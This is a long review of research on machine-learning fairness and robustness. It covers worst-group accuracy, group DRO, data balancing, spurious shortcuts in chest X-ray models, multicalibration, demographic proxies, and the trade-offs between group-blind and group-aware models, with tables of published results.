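The highest scores on Waterbirds and CelebA have barely risen. In 2024, Rudner and colleagues' method reached 93.8% on Waterbirds and 90.2% on CelebA, less than a point above the best earlier results in their comparison (92.9% and 89.8%). More importantly, some recent methods now do well without group labels at any stage.

Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, starts from an ordinary network and looks for directions in its features along which the network tends to give the right answer a low probability. It then learns a small correction to the outputs along those directions only. Without group labels, they chose the final model by its accuracy in the worst class. Their datasets include chest X-rays (CheXpert), an international registry of patients with heart attacks and other acute coronary syndromes (GRACE), and intensive-care records (MIMIC-IV). The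 arrows in the table run from worst-group accuracy without any group labels to worst-group accuracy with group labels for choosing the model.

| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% → 86.7% | 90.1% → 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% → 81.1% | 82.8% → 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 60.4% → 60.4% | 75.3% → 75.2% |
| Heart patients | 93.3% | 67.2% → 90.2% | 94.2% → 95.0% |
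| Intensive care | 72.1% | 72.1% → 71.9% | 78.2% → 79.0% |

Using group labels to select a model improves MARLA's worst-group accuracy by about 2 points at most, far less than the 10 to 24 points that methods lost without them in Idrissi and colleagues' study. MARLA's developers ran this comparison, and such comparisons usually favour the developers' own method. But another method they tested, built on an ensemble of classifiers, also reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 81.9% on CelebA without group labels. Selection without group labels probably works well here partly because the worst-served groups in both datasets belong to the rarer class, waterbirds or blond people, so worst-class accuracy is a good substitute for worst-group accuracy. It would be a poor substitute if the worst-served group were a small part of a common class.

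The clinical results vary much more. On the chest X-rays, refitting the last layer on equal numbers of each class raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6%, without group labels. Much of the problem there seems to be that the model gives too little weight to the rarer class. In the heart registry, ordinary training already served the worst group well, and Just Train Twice and AFR made that group's results worse, even when group labels were used for model selection. Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmarks have also had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the newest correction methods.

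Most of this evidence comes from older networks. Even the 2026 comparison used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, which both date from the 2010s. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that refitting the last layer can reduce reliance on backgrounds in larger image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. That is encouraging for large pretrained models because refitting one layer takes little compute, but it does not show how much the worst-served patients in a hospital would gain.

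### When balancing the data does not help

Balancing can mean breaking the link between bird and background, as in Waterbirds, or just collecting equal numbers of land and water images. The second kind leaves the link in place, because most land images would still show landbirds. Hospitals that add more women or older patients to a dataset are usually doing something closer to the second kind.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied how much training with group labels helps. They continued training a partly trained model on 11 datasets of the same size, in which a given group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated this for many attributes in chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits.

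The chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when it had seen none of them in this second stage as when it had seen only them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had not trained on any of them. Across the real datasets, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% improved accuracy for that group by an estimated 0 to 14 points.

The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Groups were not consistently more likely to improve if they were rare in the first stage of training, if the first model served them badly, or if their classes were very uneven. Patients with support devices, for example, accounted for less than 20% of the first-stage X-rays but gained nothing from a larger share of the X-rays later in training.

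Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how far apart the groups are in the model's internal features. If the model represents older and younger patients with the same diagnosis similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. They prove that when only the last layer is refit and the groups' features are nearly the same within each class, changing the mix of groups cannot have much effect on one group's accuracy in particular. In their experiments, the measured distances also correlated with the benefit. Developers can measure the distance before collecting more data, so they could use it to decide whether finding more patients from one group is worth the cost. Alloula and colleagues used it this way for two models that process both images and text.

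Where a group's share of the training data does matter, weighting only partly makes up for missing data. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) found that reweighting and group DRO helped under-represented groups, but less than a better mix of training data did. Counting 56 bird images twenty times each gives them more influence but doesn't show the model any new birds. Even equal numbers may not be enough if the groups follow different patterns. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting the group sizes did not remove the error gaps when compressing large datasets into small artificial ones.

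### Levelling down and raising the minimum

Suppose an ordinary model is right about 95% of group A and 70% of group B. A developer could close the gap by lowering group A's accuracy to 70%, but this would help nobody. Another model might be right about 88% of group A and 80% of group B, which leaves an 8-point gap but raises group B's accuracy by 10 points. A developer would prefer the model with equal accuracy only if they valued equality more than raising the lowest group's accuracy.

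Group DRO and worst-group accuracy both reflect the aim of improving results for the worst-served group, which Cairney-Leeming and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls. Liu and colleagues distinguish this aim from that of much fairness research, which explicitly tries to equalise losses between groups. Making predictions worse for the better-served group never improves the score on a max-min objective, which counts only the worst-served group, but it need not lower the score either. Group accuracies of 95% and 70% score the same as 70% and 70%, so developers need a second criterion, such as average accuracy, to choose between them.

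Raising accuracy on the worst-served group can still lower it on other groups. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' figures imply that group DRO lowered accuracy on the two common groups from 98.6% to at most 93.6%. On CelebA, for every 10,000 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, group DRO made about 35 fewer mistakes on blond men than standard training did, and about 305 more on everyone else.

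Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on where people will use the model. If all four groups were equally common there, average accuracy would rise from 85% to at least 91% on Waterbirds, and from 83% to at least 89% on CelebA, because the rare groups would gain more than the common ones lost. If the groups were mixed as they were in training, the case for group DRO would depend on treating mistakes about the worst-served group as more serious than other mistakes.

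Some of the loss in average accuracy was avoidable. Rudner and colleagues' method beat group DRO on Waterbirds in both worst-group accuracy (93.8% against 91.4%) and average accuracy (95.6% against 93.5%). It used group labels only for the validation set.

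## Why does closing one gap leave others open?

An error gap between two groups can have a cause other than the trait that separates them. If so, balancing the groups in training doesn't remove the cause. Researchers identified one such case in models that detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays.

Models that read chest X-rays often work better for one sex than for the other. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models on images of which 0%, 50% or 100% showed women. They used two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. The models did better on men in NIH, even when they had trained only on women, and better on women in CheXpert. Cropping away the lower two fifths of each image did not close the gap, though some researchers had suspected that it arose because breast tissue obscures the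 lungs. A large gap appeared only when a model was tested on NIH images, whichever collection it had trained on. Weng and colleagues concluded that something in the datasets mattered more than anatomy.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) identified chest drains as a likely cause. Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax by inserting one of these tubes, so a visible drain often means that a doctor has already diagnosed it. The models predicted higher risks for images with drains, in both sexes and both collections, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

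Among NIH patients with a pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain. In CheXpert the shares were almost equal among patients with a pneumothorax, but among those without one, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. Drains would therefore help a model find more sick men in NIH but cause more false alarms among men in CheXpert, which could explain why the gap reversed.

Olesen and colleagues found that the models' AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on CheXpert images with the usual mix of drains, but not when they made drains equally common in men and women. They had drain labels for only 972 CheXpert cases, so they could have missed a small gap. Balancing the test images identifies the cause of the gap but does not fix the model. They suggest that ECG wires play a similar role for atelectasis, another kind of lung collapse, but report no matching test.

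### Which groups to balance

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) sets up a controlled version of this problem. Each case has an outcome Y, an attribute A that is spuriously linked to Y, and a grouping S across which a developer might notice a gap. (Earlier formulas used A for the group.) In the training data, A matches Y for 95% of one S group and 80% of the other. In the test data, A and Y are unrelated.

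In the chest X-ray version, Y is fluid around the lungs, A is a pacemaker and S is the patient's sex. The other three datasets contain celebrity photographs, online comments and coloured digits. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models, using ordinary training and four methods that take group labels. They varied which groups each method received. Two of the four methods, group DRO and resampling, give some groups more weight. A third gives each group its own output head, and the fourth makes the network's internal features similar across groups.

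The table shows what balancing does to 8,000 training cases. The counts are for each value of Y, so each column adds up to 4,000. If A and Y were unrelated, every count would be 1,000. The last two rows give test results averaged over the four datasets. Where the groups were balanced, the results are also averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| | Ordinary training | Balanced by S | Balanced by A and Y | Balanced by A, Y and S |
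|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% group, A matches Y | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,086 | 1,000 |
| 95% group, A does not match | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 80% group, A matches Y | 1,600 | 1,600 | 914 | 1,000 |
| 80% group, A does not match | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Divergence from unbiased data | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Accuracy in the worse-served S group | 70.5% | 69.4% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy gap between S groups | 6.4 points | 7.2 points | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |

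Balancing by S alone or by A alone changes nothing in the data, because the groups are already the same size. Developers have to balance A and Y together, so that cases where A points to the wrong answer count as much as cases where it points to the right one. This still leaves a smaller distortion, because most of the mismatched cases come from the 80% group. Balancing A, Y and S together removes this distortion.

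The divergence measures how far the weighted data are from the unbiased mix. If pᵢ is the share of each of the eight combinations of A, Y and S, it is

D = Σ ⅛ · ln(⅛ / pᵢ).

(The paper writes the divergence in the opposite direction, but its figures match this formula.) Across the four datasets, test performance correlated strongly (0.73 to 0.97) with the smallest divergence that a grouping allowed. This correlation is better evidence than the theoretical bound that Alloula and colleagues also give. The bound rules out almost nothing at a divergence of 0.527, where it allows the error rate to rise by 51 percentage points.

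The increase in the gap from 6.4 to 7.2 points is small relative to the standard deviations of about 4 points, so it does not show that balancing by S does harm. These figures are also averages over datasets that differ widely. With ordinary training, the gap between S groups was 19.4 points on the digits and 5.2 on the X-rays, but less than 1 point on the other two. The accuracy of the worse-served S group is firmer evidence. It rose by more than 7 points when the groups included A and Y, but did not rise when they were based on S alone.

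A developer who sees a gap between men and women may therefore do better to group the training data by something else, then measure that gap again. If the cause of the gap is unknown, guessing can backfire. Dividing the data into random groups generally made results slightly worse than ordinary training, but splitting useful groups more finely than necessary did little harm.

Group labels can help even when some are wrong. Alloula and colleagues made 1% to 50% of the A-and-Y group labels wrong but left the outcomes correct. Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but they still beat ordinary training. With half the labels wrong, accuracy in the worse-served S group was 74.1%, about midway between ordinary training and training with correct labels. The other two methods were less reliable and often did worse than ordinary training at every level of error.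 Real labelling errors may be concentrated in one group, which could do more damage than errors spread across all groups.

These experiments cover only spurious correlations. If a disease looks different in women, or if doctors record it less accurately in women, sex may still be the right grouping. The researchers also knew exactly how the test data differed from the training data, which hospitals rarely know.

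### When there are several shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, like the chest drain, that a model relies on because of a spurious correlation. Real images often contain more than one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a model must tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images. So does a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

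The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both of these features point to the wrong answer, compared with accuracy on images mixed as in the training data. The first row is for ordinary training and the others are for group DRO.

| Labels used in training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
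| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling only the background nearly closed the background gap but more than doubled the object gap, and labelling only the object did the reverse. Balanced subsampling had the same problem, but worse. With object labels alone, the background gap grew to 60.2 points. With both labels, subsampling kept every gap below 7 points, but accuracy on the usual mix of images fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Only 0.25% of the training images have both features wrong, so making the groups equal in size requires discarding nearly all the data.

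*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the pattern with a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength, which is added to a total if the feature points to the right answer and subtracted if it doesn't. The model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 1, and the background and the object each have a strength of 2. When only the object is misleading, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the model is right. If the developer removes the model's reliance on the background, the background no longer offsets the misleading object, so the total falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and the model is wrong.

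When both features are misleading, removing the background raises the total from −3 to −1, which is closer to the right answer but still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in other groups. This fits Li and colleagues' results, where labels for one shortcut widened the other gap but helped when both features were misleading.

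Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The method edits the training images, rather than using group labels, so that a feature no longer predicts the answer. Editing only the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Editing both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

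Group labels become less useful as shortcuts multiply, because the groups that matter most have few or no examples. In another of Alavi's experiments, 8,000 images of cats and dogs contained four shortcuts, each misleading 5% of the time. All four would mislead in only 0.05 images on average. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% and last-layer retraining 43.6%, while editing all four features reached 70.9%. But this requires knowing the shortcuts and editing them exactly. On UrbanCars, exact edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for last-layer retraining with group labels. When image-editing models generated the edits, the figure dropped to 72.0%.

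Learning one shortcut can also make a model rely less on another. *MiMu* (2025) studied transformers, a common type of neural network, trained on images with background and watermark shortcuts. Adding the watermark made the models rely less on the background, and their performance was often between the levels seen with each shortcut alone. A model's reliance on one shortcut is therefore a poor guide to its overall vulnerability.

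### Gaps that appear only in combinations

A model can treat men and women alike, and Black and White people alike, while treating Black women very differently from Black men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that a model flags.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
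| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can show no gap in its rate of positive predictions by race or by sex, yet have a 100-point gap between Black men and Black women. If the outcome is unrelated to race and sex, the same pattern holds for sensitivity, which is 50% for each race and each sex but either 0% or 100% for every combination of the two. Kearns and colleagues found similar but smaller gaps when they applied standard methods to real data.

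Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. An auditor also can't demand equality for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model does badly on the group made up of its own mistakes. Kearns and colleagues propose checking all groups that a simple rule can define, such as "women over 60 with diabetes". They prove that finding the groups a model treats worst is as hard as fitting the best rule of a given kind to noisy data, a standard learning problem. No efficient algorithm is guaranteed to solve that problem, but ordinary learning methods often do well in practice. They used such methods to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes.

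Combinations of group and context labels can reveal further gaps. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify a person's gender from a photograph, dividing the faces by race, age and visual conditions such as lighting, image quality and accessories. On UTKFace, one of three datasets, a standard image network classified 92.3% of all faces correctly. Its accuracy fell to 86.6% in the worst single visual condition, bright lighting, and to 65.9% in the worst combination of labels.

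The size of that last drop is uncertain. A score of 65.91% probably means 29 right answers out of 44, or a small multiple of both numbers, and it was picked as the lowest result from many small groups. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the true accuracy in a group of 44 were 92%, chance would typically move the score by about 4 points, and this score is 26 points lower.

Aslam and colleagues then retrained the models with these groups and repeated the audit. The table shows the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, for two types of network.

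| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Loss weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, ResNet-50 | 26.4 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| FairFace, ResNet-50 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 7.7 |

Group DRO narrowed the gap on two datasets but widened it on CelebA with both networks. Its largest reduction, on UTKFace with ResNet-50, came partly from lower accuracy for the better-performing groups, since overall accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.4%. Weighting the loss by group size narrowed the gap every time, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

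The worst group can also change. With the weighted loss, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on UTKFace was 74.19%. That matches 23 correct answers out of 31 but no whole number out of 44, the size of the original worst group, so a different group had probably become the worst. If so, rechecking only the original group would have overstated the improvement.

### Calibrating many groups at once

One response is to require good predictions for a very large collection of overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this multicalibration. Write f(X) for the model's score. For every group g in the collection and every score v, a multicalibrated model must satisfy

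|P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, g) − v| ≤ α,

where α is the error that the developer will tolerate. (The formal definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group.) If α is 0.02, between 28% and 32% of the people in each group with a score of 30% must have the outcome.

Calibration within a few broad groups is a much weaker guarantee than multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a specified collection. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would unfairly refuse its most reliable borrowers. Multicalibration prevents this if the collection includes a group made up of those borrowers. The collection might contain every group defined by up to four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can describe.

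Correcting each group separately does not work when groups overlap, because a correction for women can spoil the scores of older patients. The algorithm therefore makes repeated corrections:

1. Start with any model's scores.
2. Search for a group and a score where the average outcome differs from the score by more than α.
3. Move the scores of those people to match their average outcome.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

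If the people in step 3 make up a share w of the population and their score was wrong by δ, the correction lowers the average squared error by wδ². Suppose 5% of patients are older women with a score of 30%, but only 20% of them have the outcome. Lowering their scores to 20% reduces the average squared error by 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The average squared error is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 2,000 corrections of that size. Each correction improves accuracy on the data, which is why Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration essentially does not reduce accuracy.

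To use the model on new patients, developers save the corrections and apply them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. If the groups are defined by race or sex, the model needs those labels at prediction time, which makes it group-aware.

The guarantee can require a lot of data. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, describes the current results for a slightly different measure, a group's errors summed over all scores and weighted by the group's size. For a finite collection of groups, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is about 1,000 cases for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

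Small groups are harder to protect under this measure. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its scores are all 20 percentage points too high, it adds only 0.002 to the error. A model could meet a guarantee of 0.01 without fixing this, and a guarantee of 0.002 would take about 125 million cases by the same formula. Okoroafor also proves that, for some collections of groups, measuring the error of a finished model takes more computation than training a multicalibrated one, which matters to a regulator who has to check somebody else's model.

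Whether multicalibration beats ordinary training depends on the data. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that ordinary training sometimes already produced a low multicalibration error, but that correcting the scores afterwards generally lowered it further. Developers can therefore measure an ordinary model's multicalibration error first and correct its scores only if the error is too high.

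Like calibration within a few groups, multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine daily forecasts of an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. Both forecasts prove correct over ten days, but the dry days were given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. The researchers argue that this is not discrimination, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

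Calibrating a model for every recorded group does not necessarily remove shortcuts. If chest drains accompany pneumothorax in a hospital's records, a model that relies on the drains can be well calibrated for men, women and every other group in those records. It could still fail on patients who have not yet been treated and so have no drain. To detect this failure, the hospital would have to record which patients have drains and include patients without them as a group.

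## What does leaving the label out cost, and what does it protect?

A bank that keeps race and sex out of its lending model can tell every applicant that someone of another race or sex with the same record would have received the same decision. This is the strongest argument for a group-blind model. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, liken it to older colour-blind arguments about race. A person who must meet a higher standard for a loan than a member of another group may consider that unjust, and many American anti-discrimination laws are based on the same idea.

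Leaving the label out also has practical advantages. People can get a prediction without giving sensitive data, which they often prefer to keep private. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who hide their sex when the other sex dominates the field, because they fear discrimination. Leaving the label out also prevents a hospital from building a broad category such as "Asian", which covers people with very different risks, into a rule that it then applies for decades. The policy is easy to check, while measuring an error gap takes data and statistical judgement. Wu and colleagues describe a related idea, process fairness, in which people come to trust an open procedure even if the model sometimes errs.

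These arguments are weaker if the other inputs reveal the group anyway.

### How a model can recover the group

A proxy is an input that partly reveals a person's group. Danesi and colleagues cite postal codes, employment history and spending patterns as proxies for race in credit scoring, and schools and extracurricular activities as proxies for sex in hiring.

Several weak proxies can together reveal group membership. Suppose half of all applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and five features are each twice as common in group A, independently of one another within each group. If a bank knows only that an applicant has one of these features, the odds that the applicant belongs to group A are 2 to 1. If the applicant has all five, the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A flexible model can learn to combine the features this way without being programmed to, if group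 membership helps predict the outcome.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe the extreme case. If some calculation g recovers the group exactly from the other inputs, so that A = g(X), then any group-aware model f(X, A) can be rewritten as

f(X, g(X)).

The rewritten model does not take the label as an input, but it makes the same decision about each person as the original model. An auditor who read only the list of inputs would call it blind to the label.

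Images can contain many proxies for a group label that people cannot see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The AUROC (0.5 would be guessing) was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest and other X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

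The researchers then tested possible explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of the image predicted race almost as well as the whole image, so a developer cannot prevent an X-ray model from detecting race by covering one region.

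Later work has found more sources of the signal but has not fully explained it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review findings that a count of an X-ray's grey levels is enough to predict race, and that the direction the image was taken from contributes a lot. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that differences unrelated to biology largely explain the predictions. That may be too strong, since Gichoya and colleagues' models still worked on images from a single hospital and a single type of machine. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and that the race predictions seemed to depend on other traits that differ between racial groups.

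The problem extends beyond images. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### Inferring the group and using it

A model may contain information about a person's group without using it. Suppose a model bases its scores only on a symptom that is more common in group A. Anyone who sees the scores can guess people's groups better than chance, but the model gives everyone with the symptom the same score. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds that traces of group membership inside a model do not show that it is unfair.

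Researchers measure such traces by freezing a trained disease model and training a second, small model to predict the group from the first one's internal features. Sutariya and Petersen did this for race with chest X-ray models and got an AUROC of 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues achieved with networks trained to predict race. The images therefore contain much more information about race than the disease models kept in an easily readable form. For sex, however, Parikh and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.98 from ordinary chest X-ray models.

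Ideally, a researcher would test whether a model uses a patient's group by changing the group, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the prediction changes. Parikh and colleagues point out that this test is hard to define for medical images, because changing a patient's sex would also change their anatomy and perhaps how the disease looks.

Evidence on error gaps also doesn't settle whether to leave the label out. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models that did not receive race and tested them in two hospitals. In both hospitals, no model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But with the same cut-off for every racial group, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the models in one hospital and 54 in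 the other. The typical difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images in the first hospital and 6 in the second.

The same pattern appeared with an image network that had random weights, so it does not require a network that has learned about race from earlier training. The researchers suggest that developers examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether changing it would help. A strictly group-blind policy rules out separate cut-offs, so a hospital following one could not act on what that examination found.

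### Training with the label and then hiding it

A common compromise is to use the label in training to make a model select each group at similar rates, then withhold it when the model makes predictions. Lipton and colleagues argue that this can be worse than using the label openly.

Researchers simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past employer had hired purely on experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but tended to be greater for women. When the researchers trained a model to equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input, it favoured candidates with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because they had short hair, and accepted some less experienced men because they had long hair.

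In a smaller invented case, an employer has four places for six candidates and wants to hire two men and two women. The hidden-label model can reach that result only by adding more than eight years' worth of credit for long hair, and the table uses nine.

| | Years of experience | Hair | Experience only | Bonus for long hair | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 14 | Short | Hired | Hired | Hired |
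| Man 2 | 13 | Short | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Man 3 | 10 | Long | Hired | Hired | Rejected |
| Woman 1 | 12 | Short | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman 2 | 8 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| Woman 3 | 5 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |
| Average experience of those hired | | | 12.25 | 9.25 | 11.75 |

The bonus produces equal numbers but rejects the most experienced woman. Separate cut-offs, such as 13 years for men and 8 for women, also produce equal numbers, and they select the most experienced candidates of each sex.

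Lipton and colleagues prove a general version. As in Rambachan and colleagues' theorem, the best rule is a separate cut-off for each group, applied to group-aware predictions. Any other rule with the same hiring rates must swap some of the people this one selects for others with a lower chance of success. If s is the share of all applicants whom the best rule hires and the other rule rejects, the other rule loses

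2s × (p₁ − p₂)

in accuracy, where p₁ is the average chance of success of the people it wrongly drops and p₂ that of the people it hires instead. If s is 5% and these chances are 70% and 50%, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points.

The effects on real records were smaller than in the hair example. The researchers took about 9,000 applications to a computer science master's programme that had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, and added bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. An ordinary model without the label admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. Training with the hidden label raised this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%. The hidden-label method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose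 records resembled men's.

In four of five public datasets, separate cut-offs for each group made selection rates almost equal, at the same accuracy as the hidden-label method. The hidden-label method made them almost equal in only one. The comparison used a single hidden-label method, which relies on an approximation, so a better one might narrow the difference, but it could not be more accurate than the best separate cut-offs at the same selection rates.

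*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. A hidden-label admissions model favours applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. It would therefore penalise a woman for entering machine learning, which could reinforce the segregation the method was meant to correct.

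Lipton and colleagues face good objections. Their theorem assumes full knowledge of the population, but an employer with few records from one group may set that group's cut-off badly. It also measures accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. The moral objection is that separate cut-offs deliberately treat equally qualified people differently. Lipton and colleagues accept that some people would call this discrimination, and do not claim it is always right. An employer who rejects both methods can keep a single standard and accept unequal hiring rates.

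The argument also does not apply to every use of labels in training. Lipton and colleagues criticize a method that equalizes selection rates by giving weight to irrelevant features, whereas group DRO on the bird photographs uses labels to stop a model from relying on an irrelevant feature, the background. Proxies can even be useful when nobody has recorded the group. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used other recorded features, such as nose size, to help train face models, and they report smaller gaps by sex and age.

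### Does removing group information help in a new hospital?

The best evidence for a stronger form of group blindness comes from medical images. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on records from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured the gap in missed disease, which is the difference between groups in the share of sick patients a model wrongly clears.

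In Boston, models whose internal features contained more information about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. The researchers highlight correlations from 0.59, for sex in diagnosing collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age in identifying normal X-rays. Some training methods closed these gaps with little loss of overall performance, but the improvement often did not hold elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and group, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

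A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared several ways to choose across 42 combinations of hospital data, diagnosis and group. On average, picking the model that revealed least about the group led to smaller gaps in the new data than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The best training method was adversarial. It trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail.

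The p-values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they don't measure how much smaller the gaps were. The test used could not produce a value that low from 42 results per method, so the researchers probably ran it on many resampled versions of the same results, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

It also does not support refusing to collect labels, because the adversarial method needs each training patient's group, and so does measuring how much a model reveals about that group.

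Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing group information cannot improve predictions when the test data resemble the training data. Removing information that helps prediction lowers accuracy, and an ideal ordinary model would already ignore information that doesn't help. The proof assumes unlimited data, but their experiments were consistent with it. Across 11 combinations of medical dataset and group, removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups.

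They then added biases to the training data and tested on unaltered data, so the link between group and outcome differed between training and testing. Removal helped only when the bias affected how the disease looked in one group and the group was easy to recognise from the image. It helped little when the bias came from different base rates or wrong diagnoses. Removal made predictions considerably worse when the group was hard to recognise. These results do not contradict Yang and colleagues, who measured gaps, because a method can shrink a gap while making predictions worse for everyone.

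Parikh and colleagues explain why removing all trace of the group can widen error gaps. A model whose features are distributed identically in both groups must flag the same share of each. Suppose 50% of group A and 10% of group B are sick, and the model flags a share r of both. Its error rate is at least |50% − r| in group A and at least |r − 10%| in group B, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40 points, and all of that error can fall on one group.

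A milder version makes the features alike only among people with the same outcome, so sick people in group A resemble sick people in group B, and healthy people in A resemble healthy people in B. The model can still reflect different base rates. Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on seven tasks, after removing half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, and the overall AUROC.

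| | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, all group information removed | Gap, removed within each outcome | AUROC, ordinary → all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 28 | 40 | 8 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
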